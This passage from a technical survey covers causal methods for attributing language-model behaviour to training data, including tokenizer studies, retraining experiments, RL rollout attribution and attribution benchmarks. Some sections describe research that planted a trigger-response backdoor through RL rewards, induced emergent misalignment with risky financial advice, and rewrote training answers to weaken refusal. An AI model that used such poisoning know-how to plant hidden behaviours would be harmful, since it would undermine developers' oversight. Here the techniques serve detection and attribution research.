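An arbitrary cutoff can also create a natural experiment. Students who just pass a scholarship exam resemble those who just fail, so a jump in later earnings at the pass mark is probably due to the scholarship. This is a **regression discontinuity** design. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) applied it to tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. The treatment is an entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary rather than a training example.

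Common methods build the vocabulary by adding strings one at a time, in an order based on how often their parts occur together, until it reaches a preset size such as 32,000. The strings just past this cutoff are much like the last ones added. The researchers compared the log-probability that a model gave to strings on either side, assuming that it would have changed smoothly across the cutoff if none of them had been in the vocabulary. In a model with 57 million parameters, the averages were −7.72 for strings in the vocabulary and −10.60 for strings outside it, so having its own token made a string about 17 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the factor was about 2.7. The design identifies the effect only for strings near the cutoff. It could also work for training examples if a developer kept every document that scored above some threshold on a quality filter and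 recorded the scores of the rest.

Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, studied Books3, a collection of pirated books that developers could use as training data. They tested leading commercial and open models on 12,916 books, some in the collection and some not, by asking each model to fill in a missing name. Comparing the two groups directly would be confounded, because a famous book is more likely both to be in the collection and to be quoted elsewhere. They therefore used the pattern of publication years in Books3 as an *instrumental variable*, something that changes the chance of treatment but affects the outcome in no other way.

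The models did significantly better on books in the collection, especially less popular ones, plausibly because a model can learn about a popular book from many other sources. But a book's publication year may also affect how much other text discusses it, which would undermine the instrument. *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, a critique of the study, puts the reported gains at 21–23% for some models and objects that filling in names is a very narrow definition of performance.

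### Word counts as causes

A researcher who has only a finished model and its training corpus can still compare word counts from the corpus with the model's answers. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022) examines whether models answer factual questions by relying on which words appear together. In the paper's example, a model completing "Barack Obama was born in" might ignore the word "born" and answer "Chicago" if Chicago is the place that most often appears in the same sentence as Obama.

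They first drew a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly affects. In this graph, facts about the world affect how often two names appear together. The facts, these counts and the ways of wording a fact produce the sentences of the corpus. The corpus shapes the model, and the model and the question produce the answer. The wording affects both the corpus and the question, which makes it a possible confounder.

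The graph determines which variables to adjust for. If *Z* stands for those variables, the probability of an answer Y after setting a possible cause X by intervention, written do(X), is

P(Y | do(X)) = sum over z of P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

In words, one compares cases that differ in X but share the same *z*, then averages over *z*. Elazar and colleagues did this for three possible causes, pairing each treated case with the most similar untreated one. For example, the browser Safari appears in 269 sentences with Apple and 256 with Google, so Apple is its most frequent companion and Google serves as the control. To detect models that ignore the wording, they also wrote 194 patterns that change the meaning, such as "was sold to" in place of "is a product of".

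The table shows estimated effects, in percentage points, on how often the model chose the answer in question. BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa are families of language models that fill in missing words.

| Possible cause | Variables held fixed | BERT-base | 25 BERT models with different seeds | Four sizes of ALBERT | RoBERTa, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact sentence is in the corpus | Wording, fact, subject–answer count | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.2 to 6.3 | 5.4 |
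| The answer is the most common one with this wording | Whether the exact sentence is in the corpus | 12.4 | 9.1 | 3.1 to 8.2 | 16.6 |
| The answer is the most common one with this subject | Subject–answer count, in five bands | 18.5 | 17.8 | 14.0 to 16.5 | 5.8 |

In the same analysis of untrained models, which the corpus can't have affected, most estimates were close to zero, but those for wording ranged from −3.5 to 3.6. The smallest ALBERT estimate for wording could therefore easily be noise. The effects behind the averages also varied widely by kind of fact. Across the 25 BERT models, the effect of the subject's most common companion was about 58 points for manufacturers and capitals but only 2 for places of birth. The Obama example is about a place of birth, so it belongs to one of the relations with the weakest evidence for this shortcut.

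All of this depends on the graph containing every variable that affects both the counts and the answers. Elazar and colleagues call this a strong and untestable assumption, and they did not calculate how large a hidden confounder would have to be to explain their results. The subject's name could be one such confounder. A car called the Ferrari 365 will often share a sentence with "Ferrari", and a model could also guess the maker from the name alone. The bands for the counts are also broad. Paris shares 31,535 sentences with France and 3,042 with Germany, but both counts fall in the top band, so the adjustment treats them as equal.

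The same corpus statistic can correlate with better or worse model performance depending on how it is calculated. *LMD3* used numerical representations of text to measure how densely training data cover the area around a test question. When the researchers added copies or paraphrases of test questions to a model's fine-tuning data, density and accuracy rose together. The relationship was weaker in a Pythia model's pretraining data, which they had not altered. There, text in denser areas was slightly easier for the model to predict when the researchers calculated density from the nearest training passages, but harder when they used a random sample of passages.

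### Editing documents and retraining

Researchers can test a correlation found in a corpus by changing the relevant documents and training again. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) reduced the compute this requires by repeating only a short stretch of training. They started from an early checkpoint of OLMo 2, edited the documents that came next, and trained the 1-billion-parameter model for 500 steps or the 7-billion-parameter model for 150. They kept everything else the same, including the order of the other documents. Repeated runs on identical data still differed slightly because of how the computation was spread over several processors, so they ran each condition three to five times.

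The first case study tested whether a model learns a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, from documents that mention both names. The researchers picked facts that the model first answered correctly at the end of a stretch of training and kept answering correctly afterwards. They replaced every document in that stretch that contained both names, which made up 0.5% to 4.7% of the total. Accuracy on these facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the baseline of always giving the most common answer for that kind of fact. Replacing every document that mentioned either name brought accuracy down to that baseline, but this meant changing 17% to 44% of the documents. In both cases, accuracy on other facts hardly changed.

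They also ran the reverse test, moving documents with both names forward from the next stretch. The model then learned more of the facts early, though not all of them. Documents that mention both names therefore cause learning, as the correlation suggests, but they explain only part of it. The rest may come from documents earlier in training, or from chains of documents that link the two names indirectly.

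This supports only part of what Elazar and colleagues claimed. A document that mentions both Paris and France may also state that Paris is the capital of France, so removing it removes both the statement and the co-occurrence. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model learned the fact or only which names appear together. A better test would remove only the documents that mention both names without stating the fact, then ask questions with altered meanings as well.

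The second case study tested gender bias with sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun, where the model has to decide which person the pronoun refers to. The researchers chose sentence pairs that the model got right when the pronoun matched the stereotype for the occupation and wrong when it didn't. They then changed the stereotypical pronouns to the opposite gender in documents that mentioned those occupations. This altered 4.5% to 12.1% of the documents but less than 1% of the tokens. The bias shrank in both models for both male and female stereotypes, most clearly in the smaller model, which had been more biased. The evidence is weaker for the larger model, where the tests used only 29 and 18 sentence pairs. Because the edit changed pronouns throughout each document, whoever they referred to, the result doesn't show that the pronouns for the workers caused the bias.

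For the third, they used multiple-choice questions, many of which don't reduce to a pair of names. They found relevant documents with two search methods, one that matches keywords and one that compares numerical representations of meaning. For each question they replaced the 1,000 highest-scoring documents. The table shows accuracy, in percent, on questions that the model had originally learned during the stretch:

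| Test | Parameters | Original documents | Keyword matches replaced | Meaning matches replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 1 billion | 89.8 | 76.0 | 86.0 |
| MMLU | 7 billion | 84.8 | 46.8 | 57.1 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 1 billion | 88.7 | 70.2 | 78.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 7 billion | 78.0 | 65.3 | 70.0 |
| SciQ (science) | 1 billion | 89.8 | 48.3 | 59.4 |
| SciQ | 7 billion | 80.6 | 50.6 | 55.0 |

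The first run had answered all these questions correctly, yet accuracy with the original documents was below 100%, which shows how much of the learning at this stage was luck. Replacing documents lowered accuracy every time, but never to the baseline of 25% to 28%. In all but one comparison, moving relevant documents earlier in training raised accuracy on questions that the model would otherwise have learned later. The biggest gain was for the larger model on SciQ, where accuracy rose from 11.9% to 59.4% with keyword matches.

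Imperfect searching may explain some of the remaining accuracy. Nadkarni and colleagues had another language model check samples of the matched documents from all the factual tests. It judged that 10% to 61% of them contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the test and search method. Keyword search found more relevant documents than search by meaning, and replacing its matches also lowered accuracy more.

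As with fine-tuning experiments, each result measures only what one stretch of documents added to what the model had already learned. All the edits also came early, within the first 6,000 steps, and the researchers measured the outcome as soon as the stretch ended. If they had finished the training run, the model might have learned the missing facts from later documents, and the differences could have disappeared.

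## When the model chooses its own training data

The designs so far start from a pool of examples that doesn't depend on the model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training data. A language model writes answers, called rollouts, to some prompts, a reward function scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The updated model then writes the next batch. If the algorithm skips an early rollout, the model changes slightly and may write different answers for the rest of training. The same happens whenever developers repeatedly train a model on its own output.

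A list of zeros and ones can't describe such runs, because there is no fixed pool of data to number. Two runs that differ in one early rollout may have no later rollouts in common. In *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, Rege therefore attributes behaviour to an *occurrence*, which is one piece of data at one point in one run. The treatment is the weight of that occurrence in its update, which is 1 in the actual run. A weight of 0 means the model still collected the data but did not learn from it, while everything before that point stays the same.

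### Replay and intervention

A definition of an effect must also specify what happens to the later data when the weight changes. **Replay** holds that data fixed, so the changed model trains on what the original model collected. **Intervention** lets the changed model collect its own later data. Medicine makes a similar distinction. A painkiller may speed recovery both directly and by letting patients exercise more, so its total effect can differ from its effect with exercise held fixed.

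A two-armed bandit, a learning problem named after slot machines, is simple enough to calculate both. In each round the learner pulls arm 1 with probability *p* and arm 0 otherwise, and the arm pays 1 or 0. A payment changes the log-odds of *p* as follows, where η is the step size:

arm 1 pays: add η / p
arm 0 pays: subtract η / (1 − p)

A pull that pays nothing changes nothing. Dividing by the probability of the pull compensates for arms that the learner rarely tries.

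Suppose arm 1 always pays and arm 0 never does. Let *p* start at 0.25, and let the step size be 0.275 (a quarter of the natural logarithm of 3). In round one the learner pulls arm 1, and the payment raises *p* to 0.5. The outcome is the value of *p* after round two.

| Second pull | Probability with the first update | Probability without it | Final *p* with the first update | Final *p* without it |
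|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.634 | 0.50 |
| Arm 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The replay effect of the first update is 0.134 if the second pull was arm 1 and 0.25 if it was arm 0, which averages 0.192. To measure the intervention effect, the second pull must follow the changed probabilities. The expected outcome is then 0.567 with the update and 0.3125 without it, so the effect is 0.254, and replay leaves out about a quarter of it.

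The missing part comes from the change in what the learner collects. Let *c* be one possible course of the later data, Q(*c*) its probability and F(*c*) the outcome it leads to, with a subscript of 1 or 0 for the weight of the first update. Then

intervention effect = sum of Q1(c) × [F1(c) − F0(c)] + sum of [Q1(c) − Q0(c)] × F0(c)

The first sum is the expected replay effect, 0.192. The second is 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.0625. Rege proves the version for a very small change in weight, where the two terms follow from the product rule. The second term is zero when the later data don't depend on the model, as in ordinary training on a fixed dataset. It is also zero if every possible sequence of later data leads to the same outcome.

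### When the signs disagree

Replay and intervention can also give effects in opposite directions. In Rege's example, the first round is the same, but arm 0 now gives a reward almost as reliably as arm 1, and the second step is much larger. If arm 0 gives a reward 99% of the time and the second step size is 2, the learner almost always gets a reward in round two, and *p* jumps from 0.5 to either 0.982 or 0.018, depending on the arm.

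Suppose slightly more weight on the first payment had made *p* 0.51 instead of 0.50 before the second pull. If that pull was arm 1, dividing by 0.51 makes the step smaller, and *p* ends at 0.9813 instead of 0.9820. If arm 0 paid, dividing by 0.49 makes the step down larger, and *p* ends at 0.0173 instead of 0.0180. With the later data fixed, the extra weight therefore appears to turn the learner away from arm 1. But raising *p* to 0.51 also makes the learner one percentage point more likely to pull arm 1, and pulling arm 1 instead of arm 0 moves the final *p* from about 0.02 to about 0.98. This raises the expected final *p* by nearly 0.01, much more than the 0.0007 lost through the changed step sizes. Per unit of weight, the formulas give about −0.018 for expected replay and +0.246 for intervention.

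In the proof, the reversal comes from the division by the pull's probability, combined with a very large step. The paper informally attributes it to unrewarded pulls pushing the learner toward the better arm, but an unrewarded pull has no effect under this update rule.

Small steps rule out such cases, at least over short periods. If *p* stays between *k* and 1 − *k* and every step size is at most *k*/(1 − *k*), the gap between intervention and expected replay for the final *p* is at most

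(rounds left) × (step size) × (sum of later step sizes) / (16k³)

With *k* at 0.25, a step size of 0.01 and one round left, the bound is 0.0004, while the replay effect can be as large as 0.01. With 100 rounds left, the bound is 4, which is too large to be useful. A small learning rate alone is therefore a weak reason to trust replay over a long run.

### What replay cannot reveal

Even with more replay information, a researcher can't determine the intervention effect in general. This is true even of the researcher Rege imagines, who knows the probability of every possible course of later data in the original process and what the final outcome would be for each course at every weight.

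The proof uses a learner whose state is a single number. After round one the state equals the occurrence's weight minus 1, so it is 0 in the actual run. Round two produces a 1 with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−γ × state))

and a 0 otherwise, where γ describes how the environment responds to the learner. The final outcome is simply whatever round two produced.

In the actual run the state is 0, so round two produces a 1 half the time whatever γ is. Replay gives no information about γ either, because it fixes the second observation, which determines the outcome. But removing the first occurrence sets the state to −1. The expected outcome then stays at 0.5 if γ is 0, falls to 0.12 if γ is 2, and rises to 0.88 if γ is −2. Replay can't distinguish these environments, so the effect is not identifiable. More logs from the original process would not help, because the learner is in state 0 in all of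 them. Identifying the effect would require changing the weight and collecting new data.

### Reweighting the logs

The effect becomes identifiable if the learner influences later data only through its actions, and the researcher knows the probability of each action. The contexts it faces and the rewards it gets may depend on what happened before, but not directly on its internal state. Rege shows that one can then calculate the effect from the original logs:

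1. Run the changed learner through a log to find what its state would have been at each round.
2. For each later action, divide the probability that the changed learner would have taken it by the probability that the original learner did.
3. Multiply these ratios together to get the log's weight.
4. Average the changed learner's final outcomes over the logs, using these weights.

In the first bandit example, removing the first update gives a weight of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 to a log with arm 1 and a weight of 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 to a log with arm 0. The weighted average is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.3125, which is exactly the outcome under intervention.

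This requires overlap, meaning that the original learner could have made any choice the changed learner might make. A language model that always picks its most likely next token can violate this requirement, since the logs contain no other choices. The researcher also needs to know the update rule and be able to compute the final outcome from the logged data.

Reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts with a fixed reward function fits the conditions fairly well, because the model's token probabilities are known. A curriculum that chooses the next prompts based on tests of the current model would not fit, unless the logs included those tests. Rege proves that unknown dependence of this kind makes the effect unidentifiable again, whether it is in the contexts or the rewards.

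Identification also assumes unlimited logs that share the same history up to the occurrence, whereas a developer usually has one. The weights become extremely uneven over many rounds. If each round's ratio were independently 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, it would take about nine logs to match one unweighted log after ten rounds, and about 70,000 after 50 rounds. The theorem shows that logs can contain the answer, but it does not provide a practical method for long runs.

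### Cutting off the later rounds

One compromise lets the later data respond to the changed learner for a limited number of rounds. After that, the changed learner keeps training, but on data that follow the original learner's choices. A limit of zero rounds gives expected replay, and no limit gives intervention. The error is the sum of the contributions that data shifts in the omitted rounds would have made.

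Rege's bound on this error depends on how much of the original change survives each update, how strongly data collection responds to the model, and how much the outcome depends on the data collected. Suppose the first round contributes at most 0.01 and that limit shrinks by 10% each round. The total is then at most 0.1, and following the first 22 rounds reduces the possible error to about 0.01. If the limit doesn't shrink and 1,000 rounds remain, following 22 of them leaves 98% of the possible error.

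Many practical methods also measure the outcome at a nearby checkpoint, so they leave out later learning as well as later data, which can reverse a conclusion. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) give two examples from LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, where a training sample looked harmful over a short period but helped in the long run. Short-term scores also tended to overrate samples from late in a landing attempt.

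### Reinforcement learning in practice

Most recent methods for language models estimate the effect of training data on a single update. They build on *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which measured how the records from one round affect that round's update. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026) scores each answer by whether its gradient points the same way as the gradient from a set of good human-preferred solutions, and discards answers with negative scores before the update. *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares each answer's gradient with the average gradient of its batch, which assumes that most of the batch is useful for training.

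Both filters improved training, but neither estimates how the finished model would differ if it had not been trained on a given answer. Agreement with the batch would also be a poor way to trace the source of an unwanted behaviour if most of the batch trained the model towards it.

Liu and colleagues target the intervention effect over several rounds. Their estimator follows a small change in the parameters through each later update, with one term for replay and another for the shift in the data. They tested it on simulated robots (Ant and HalfCheetah) and a grid-navigation game (FrozenLake) by removing training records and retraining with later rollouts collected afresh. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual effects:

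| Task | Removed at a time | TracIn | Replay term only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,096 records | 0.055 | 0.191 | 0.192 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,096 records | 0.138 | 0.218 | 0.218 |
| FrozenLake | One record | 0.538 | 0.461 | 0.687 |

The data shift made no difference in the robot tests, but these covered only two rounds, so the shift had little time to build up. The estimator also missed most of the variation in the actual effects, with correlations of about 0.2, so this result is weak evidence that the shift is small. The second term seems to have helped in FrozenLake, which used a learning rate 50 times higher, although the replay-only figure has a standard error of 0.16.

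In their language-model test, they used only the replay term. They trained the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo to write less toxic text, and every two rounds they removed the 10% of samples with the worst scores and retrained on the rest. Toxicity fell to the same level more than three times as fast as with standard training. Replay suits this use because the retraining within each two-round window reuses the stored rollouts. It would be less suited to determining whether the model would have become toxic without a particular early rollout.

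That kind of question calls for retraining with new rollouts. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour in a 1.5-billion-parameter model by rewarding it for answering the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". Ten supervised examples had already introduced the association. Retraining without the rollouts that earned the bonus reduced the behaviour on 7, 3 and 6 of 20 test prompts for three seeds, while removing the same number of other rollouts changed nothing. If each retrained model generated its own later answers, as this kind of training normally requires, these are intervention effects for the whole group of rollouts. The estimates are rough, because in a closely matched experiment the behaviour appeared on 40% to 100% of the test prompts, depending on the seed.

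Nautiyal also tried to find the responsible rollouts with gradient scores, which ignore changes in later data. Even the best targeted scores were only about as precise as ranking training steps by gradient size alone, without any reference to "QZXBT". That ranking identified the bonus-earning rollouts with a precision of about 0.4, more than four times chance. Gradient size was informative because the training algorithm, GRPO, compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt and learns nothing from the prompt if all the rewards are equal. The planted bonus made rewards unequal, which produced larger gradients.

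## Testing cheaper attribution methods against retraining

Because repeated retraining takes so much compute, most attribution relies on calculations from one or a few trained models. These calculations depend on an assumption about how changing the data affects training. Researchers can check this assumption by retraining smaller models on random subsets of the data and comparing the outcomes with a method's predictions.

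Most of these methods estimate how a model would respond to a tiny change in an example's weight. Influence functions assume that the trained model is at a minimum of the loss, and use the gradients and curvature there to estimate where the minimum would move. EK-FAC approximates the curvature, while TRAK and TrackStar also compress the gradients. TracIn uses gradients from several checkpoints and no curvature. SOURCE divides training into a few segments and treats gradients and curvature as constant within each. MAGIC calculates the response exactly by differentiating through every step of training.

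### The linear datamodeling score

The standard measure of accuracy is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). A method gives each training example *i* a score τ(*i*) for one target and predicts the outcome of training on a subset by adding up the scores of its members. Then

LDS = rank correlation, across random subsets S, between the sum of τ(i) over S and U(S)

where U(S) is again the outcome of training on S, averaged over seeds. A method that puts the subsets in exactly the right order scores 1. Researchers usually average the score over many targets.

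Even exact effects can get a low LDS when examples interact. Heidari and colleagues describe a case with four groups of examples. The outcome is 1 if the training set includes at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4, and 0 otherwise. Each group has a Shapley value of 0.25, so every pair of groups gets the same prediction, but four of the six pairs give an outcome of 1 and two give 0. No choice of scores could rank all six pairs correctly.

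### Noise in the benchmark

*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) analyzes three sources of error in a measured LDS. The retrained outcomes vary with the random seed, the attribution scores vary with the trained model they come from, and researchers can test only a limited number of subsets.

Seed noise makes a method look worse than it is. Let λ be the variance in outcomes due to the seed divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, and let R be the number of seeds per subset. Then

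measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

On CIFAR-10, λ is 3.43. With the usual five seeds, the denominator is √(1 + 3.43/5), or about 1.30, so a true correlation of 0.50 appears as 0.39. The noise was much smaller for two language models, probably because their runs all started from the same pretrained model:

| Test | λ | Measured value of 0.50, one seed | Measured value of 0.50, five seeds |
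|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, image classifier trained from scratch | 3.43 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| QNLI (matching questions to sentences), fine-tuned BERT | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| WikiText-2 (Wikipedia text), fine-tuned GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

Testing more subsets doesn't remove this bias. The bias shrinks all methods' scores on a given test by about the same factor, so the methods usually keep the same ranking, but scores from different datasets or different numbers of seeds aren't directly comparable.

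Vary and colleagues correct the bias by training with at least two seeds per subset. They estimate the seed variance from the spread between models trained on the same subset, then subtract it from the variance of the averaged outcomes before calculating the correlation. The formula applies to ordinary correlations, so they convert the result to a rank correlation by assuming that predictions and outcomes are jointly normal. Across 220 settings, the average error from this assumption stayed below 0.006. With two seeds per subset, they could estimate the standard five-seed score just as accurately with half to a fifth as many retrainings.

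The same arithmetic applies to noise in the attribution scores. Averaging scores from several trained models usually improves a method. Vary and colleagues could predict the LDS of a large group of models from as few as two models.

The third error comes from calculating rank correlations on small samples. If the true correlation is 0.48, estimates from ten subsets average about 0.44. Averaging over thousands of targets doesn't remove this bias, but a classical correction based on Kendall's tau does. With the correction, 32 subsets gave as accurate an LDS for TRAK on CIFAR-10 as 96 subsets did without it.

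### Current scores

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, compared four methods on GPT-2 after fine-tuning it on Wikipedia text. They used 50 test passages and 400 retrained models:

| Method | LDS |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 |

MAGIC also did far better than earlier methods when Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data. It scored 0.96 on CIFAR-10, where earlier methods reached about 0.25, and 0.97 on the language model Gemma-2B, where they did no better than guessing.

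Part of the explanation is that Ilyas and Engstrom fix the seed, which makes a perfect score possible. Methods that predict the average over seeds have a different task, so this is a case of specification mismatch. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging MAGIC's results over several seeds to predict that average. The set-up can also make a large difference to a method's score. EK-FAC scored 0.464 when Vary and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 and WikiText-2, averaging attribution scores from ten models and outcomes from five seeds.

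MAGIC requires control of the training run, so if a developer has released only the final model, it can attribute further fine-tuning but not the original training. Some training algorithms also need changes before small shifts in the data weights have predictable effects. Each target requires a backward pass through the whole run, which takes about as much compute as training. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic et al., 2026) reduces the compute needed for many targets by measuring a weighted combination of them in each pass, then estimating the separate effects from fewer passes than targets.

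### From random subsets to chosen examples

A method can have a high LDS and still make large errors on single examples. Chen and colleagues show that if the effects of training examples add up, the LDS is roughly the correlation between their estimated and true effects. Suppose 10,000 examples have effects of 1 or −1 in equal numbers, and one more has an effect of 10. A method that gets the first 10,000 right and gives the last one a score of zero has a correlation of 0.995, even though it misses the example with the largest effect.

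Conversely, a method with a modest score may still be useful for shortlisting influential examples. Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, prove that TRAK can get the exact ranking badly wrong but still separates examples with large effects from those with small ones. TRAK's main errors come from treating the model as linear and from compressing the gradients. The paper's main proofs cover models with fewer parameters than training examples, which excludes many neural networks.

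Results on random subsets also don't reliably show what happens when someone removes the top-ranked examples, so Ilyas and colleagues tested removal separately for datamodels. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, ran such tests on four open language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used influence functions to choose the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples predicted to most strengthen a model's tendency to decline unanswerable questions, and the 2.5% predicted to most weaken it. They deleted the chosen examples or doubled their weight, then retrained with the data in the same order. The effects were weak and inconsistent, often no better than for random examples and sometimes in the wrong direction.

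Rewriting the answers in the same examples changed the models' behaviour much more. Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they studied refusals of harmful requests in a 7-billion-parameter model. Its score on one safety test, where higher is better, was 0.792 before any change:

| Change | Examples predicted to support refusal | Examples predicted to oppose refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
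| Delete | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Double the weight | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
| Rewrite answers to encourage refusal | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewrite answers to discourage refusal | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |

Deleting the first two groups should have moved the score in opposite directions, but the results were identical. Rewriting doesn't test the influence estimates, because it changes what the model learns from an example. The rewriting results do suggest that influence functions can find useful places to add new answers, although rewriting random examples worked almost as well for discouraging refusal on this test.

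A weak effect from deletion can also mean that no small set of examples is responsible for the behaviour. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviours, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like this, but removing the 10% that various methods ranked highest did not make the model say it less often. For most behaviours, removing the top-ranked examples worked no better than removing random ones. Refusal was the main exception.

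Rosser and Lee also fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone. Most of the behaviours still appeared, though refusal did not increase. They suspect that the model had already learned many of these behaviours in earlier training and that fine-tuning brought them out. If so, even a perfectly accurate attribution method could not have found fine-tuning examples whose removal would eliminate those behaviours.

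Targeted removal worked better when the model had fewer other sources of the removed information. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model mostly on text related to biosecurity. The model's developers had filtered dangerous biology out of its earlier training data. Removing the 10% of tokens that MAGIC ranked highest raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for random tokens.

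Since the LDS requires many retrainings, researchers seldom measure it on large models. *LoRIF* describes a substitute called the tail-patch score. To compute it, researchers train the model for one more step on the examples a method ranks highest, then measure how much the probability of the target text rises. For most of the methods tested, a higher tail-patch score went with a higher LDS. But the score measures the response to a single step, and in Li and colleagues' clothing-image experiment, the single-step response was almost unrelated to the response after full re-optimization.

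### Planted answers

Another kind of benchmark adds documents to the training data that an attribution method should then identify. Yu and colleagues used their invented facts, counting a document as correct if it stated the fact in question. This requires no training beyond that of the model under study, but it tests whether a method finds the source of a fact rather than whether it measures each document's effect. All 50 documents that teach a fact count as correct, yet removing any one of them may have little effect because the other 49 still teach it. A method that measured leave-one-out effects perfectly could therefore fail the test.

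A method can also pass without measuring any effect. Keyword search did well throughout because the invented names made relevant documents easy to find. When Yu and colleagues added irrelevant documents with the same wording as the test questions, TRAK's success rate fell to zero.

Yu and colleagues traced many failures to the way methods combine scores for individual tokens. The gradient of the usual loss contains a factor of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives the correct token. At *p* = 0.99, the factor is 0.01, so a token the model has learned well adds little to the score. They replaced the loss with one based on log-odds, which removes this factor, and averaged only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. In one test with 50 documents per fact, the share of correct documents found by a simple gradient method rose from 0.01 to 1.00 with these changes.

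They then tested the changes by removing top-ranked documents from a separate dataset of real facts and retraining. At the largest removal size, removing the documents TRAK ranked highest reduced accuracy by 40% with the new loss, compared with 8% without it. Using only the ten best tokens had produced a large gain on planted answers, but in the removal test it changed the results by at most six points in either direction.

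Rosser and Lee's planted test shows a similar gap between finding documents and changing behaviour. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. The advice caused emergent misalignment, meaning that the model also gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. For each method, they removed the 6,000 highest-ranked examples and retrained:

| How they chose the examples | Planted examples found | Misaligned answers after retraining |
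|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Changes in the model's internal activity | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Classifier trained on internal activity | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Another language model reading the examples | 97.3% | 0.0% |

EK-FAC found slightly more planted examples than the method based on changes in activity, but removing the examples it selected left about twice as many misaligned answers. Some of this difference may be noise between runs. It could also mean that some planted examples mattered much more than others.

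### Checking someone else's attribution

Suppose a developer pays people for their data in proportion to attribution scores. The contributors can't repeat the calculation, and the developer could save money by halving every score. The LDS would not reveal this, because halving the scores leaves the order of the predictions unchanged.

*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) proposes a way for someone with much less compute to check the scores. A checker could retrain on some random subsets and measure the average squared error of the predictions. The number of runs depends on the desired precision, not on the size of the dataset. But the checker couldn't tell from an error of 0.22 alone whether that is the best any linear formula can do or whether honestly computed scores could have achieved 0.022.

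The checker therefore needs to know the lowest possible error. Saunshi and colleagues' method for measuring interactions can estimate it without finding the best scores. It takes more runs, so Karchmer and colleagues have the developer do most of them:

1. The checker sends the developer a list of random subsets and seeds, having secretly marked some for checking.
2. The developer trains a model on each subset and returns the models along with the claimed scores.
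3. The checker retrains the marked models and rejects the scores if any of the results differ.
4. If they match, the checker estimates the lowest possible error from the developer's models and the error of the claimed scores from a few more runs. The checker accepts the scores if the gap is at most about ε, a tolerance chosen in advance.

If 5% of the returned models were false, 100 random checks would have less than a 1% chance of missing them all. A developer could return a few false models undetected, but Karchmer and colleagues prove that these would not change the estimate much. The number of runs grows as 1/ε² for the checker and 1/ε³ for the developer.

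Testing attribution methods against retraining still requires retraining the full model many times, which rules out the largest models. Repeated runs must also match closely enough to compare, and Nadkarni and colleagues' runs did not match exactly.

The check is also poor at catching errors in individual payments. At an inclusion rate of one half, with inclusion coded as +1 and exclusion as −1, the gap equals the sum of the squared errors in the scores. With ε at 0.01, a developer could therefore raise one contributor's score by 0.1 without detection. Catching an increase of 0.01 would require an ε of 0.0001, which makes 1/ε² 100 million. A contributor who doubts a single score would do better to compare random runs with and without their data. For a yes-or-no outcome, they could estimate that effect with a standard error of 0.01 from about 10,000 runs.
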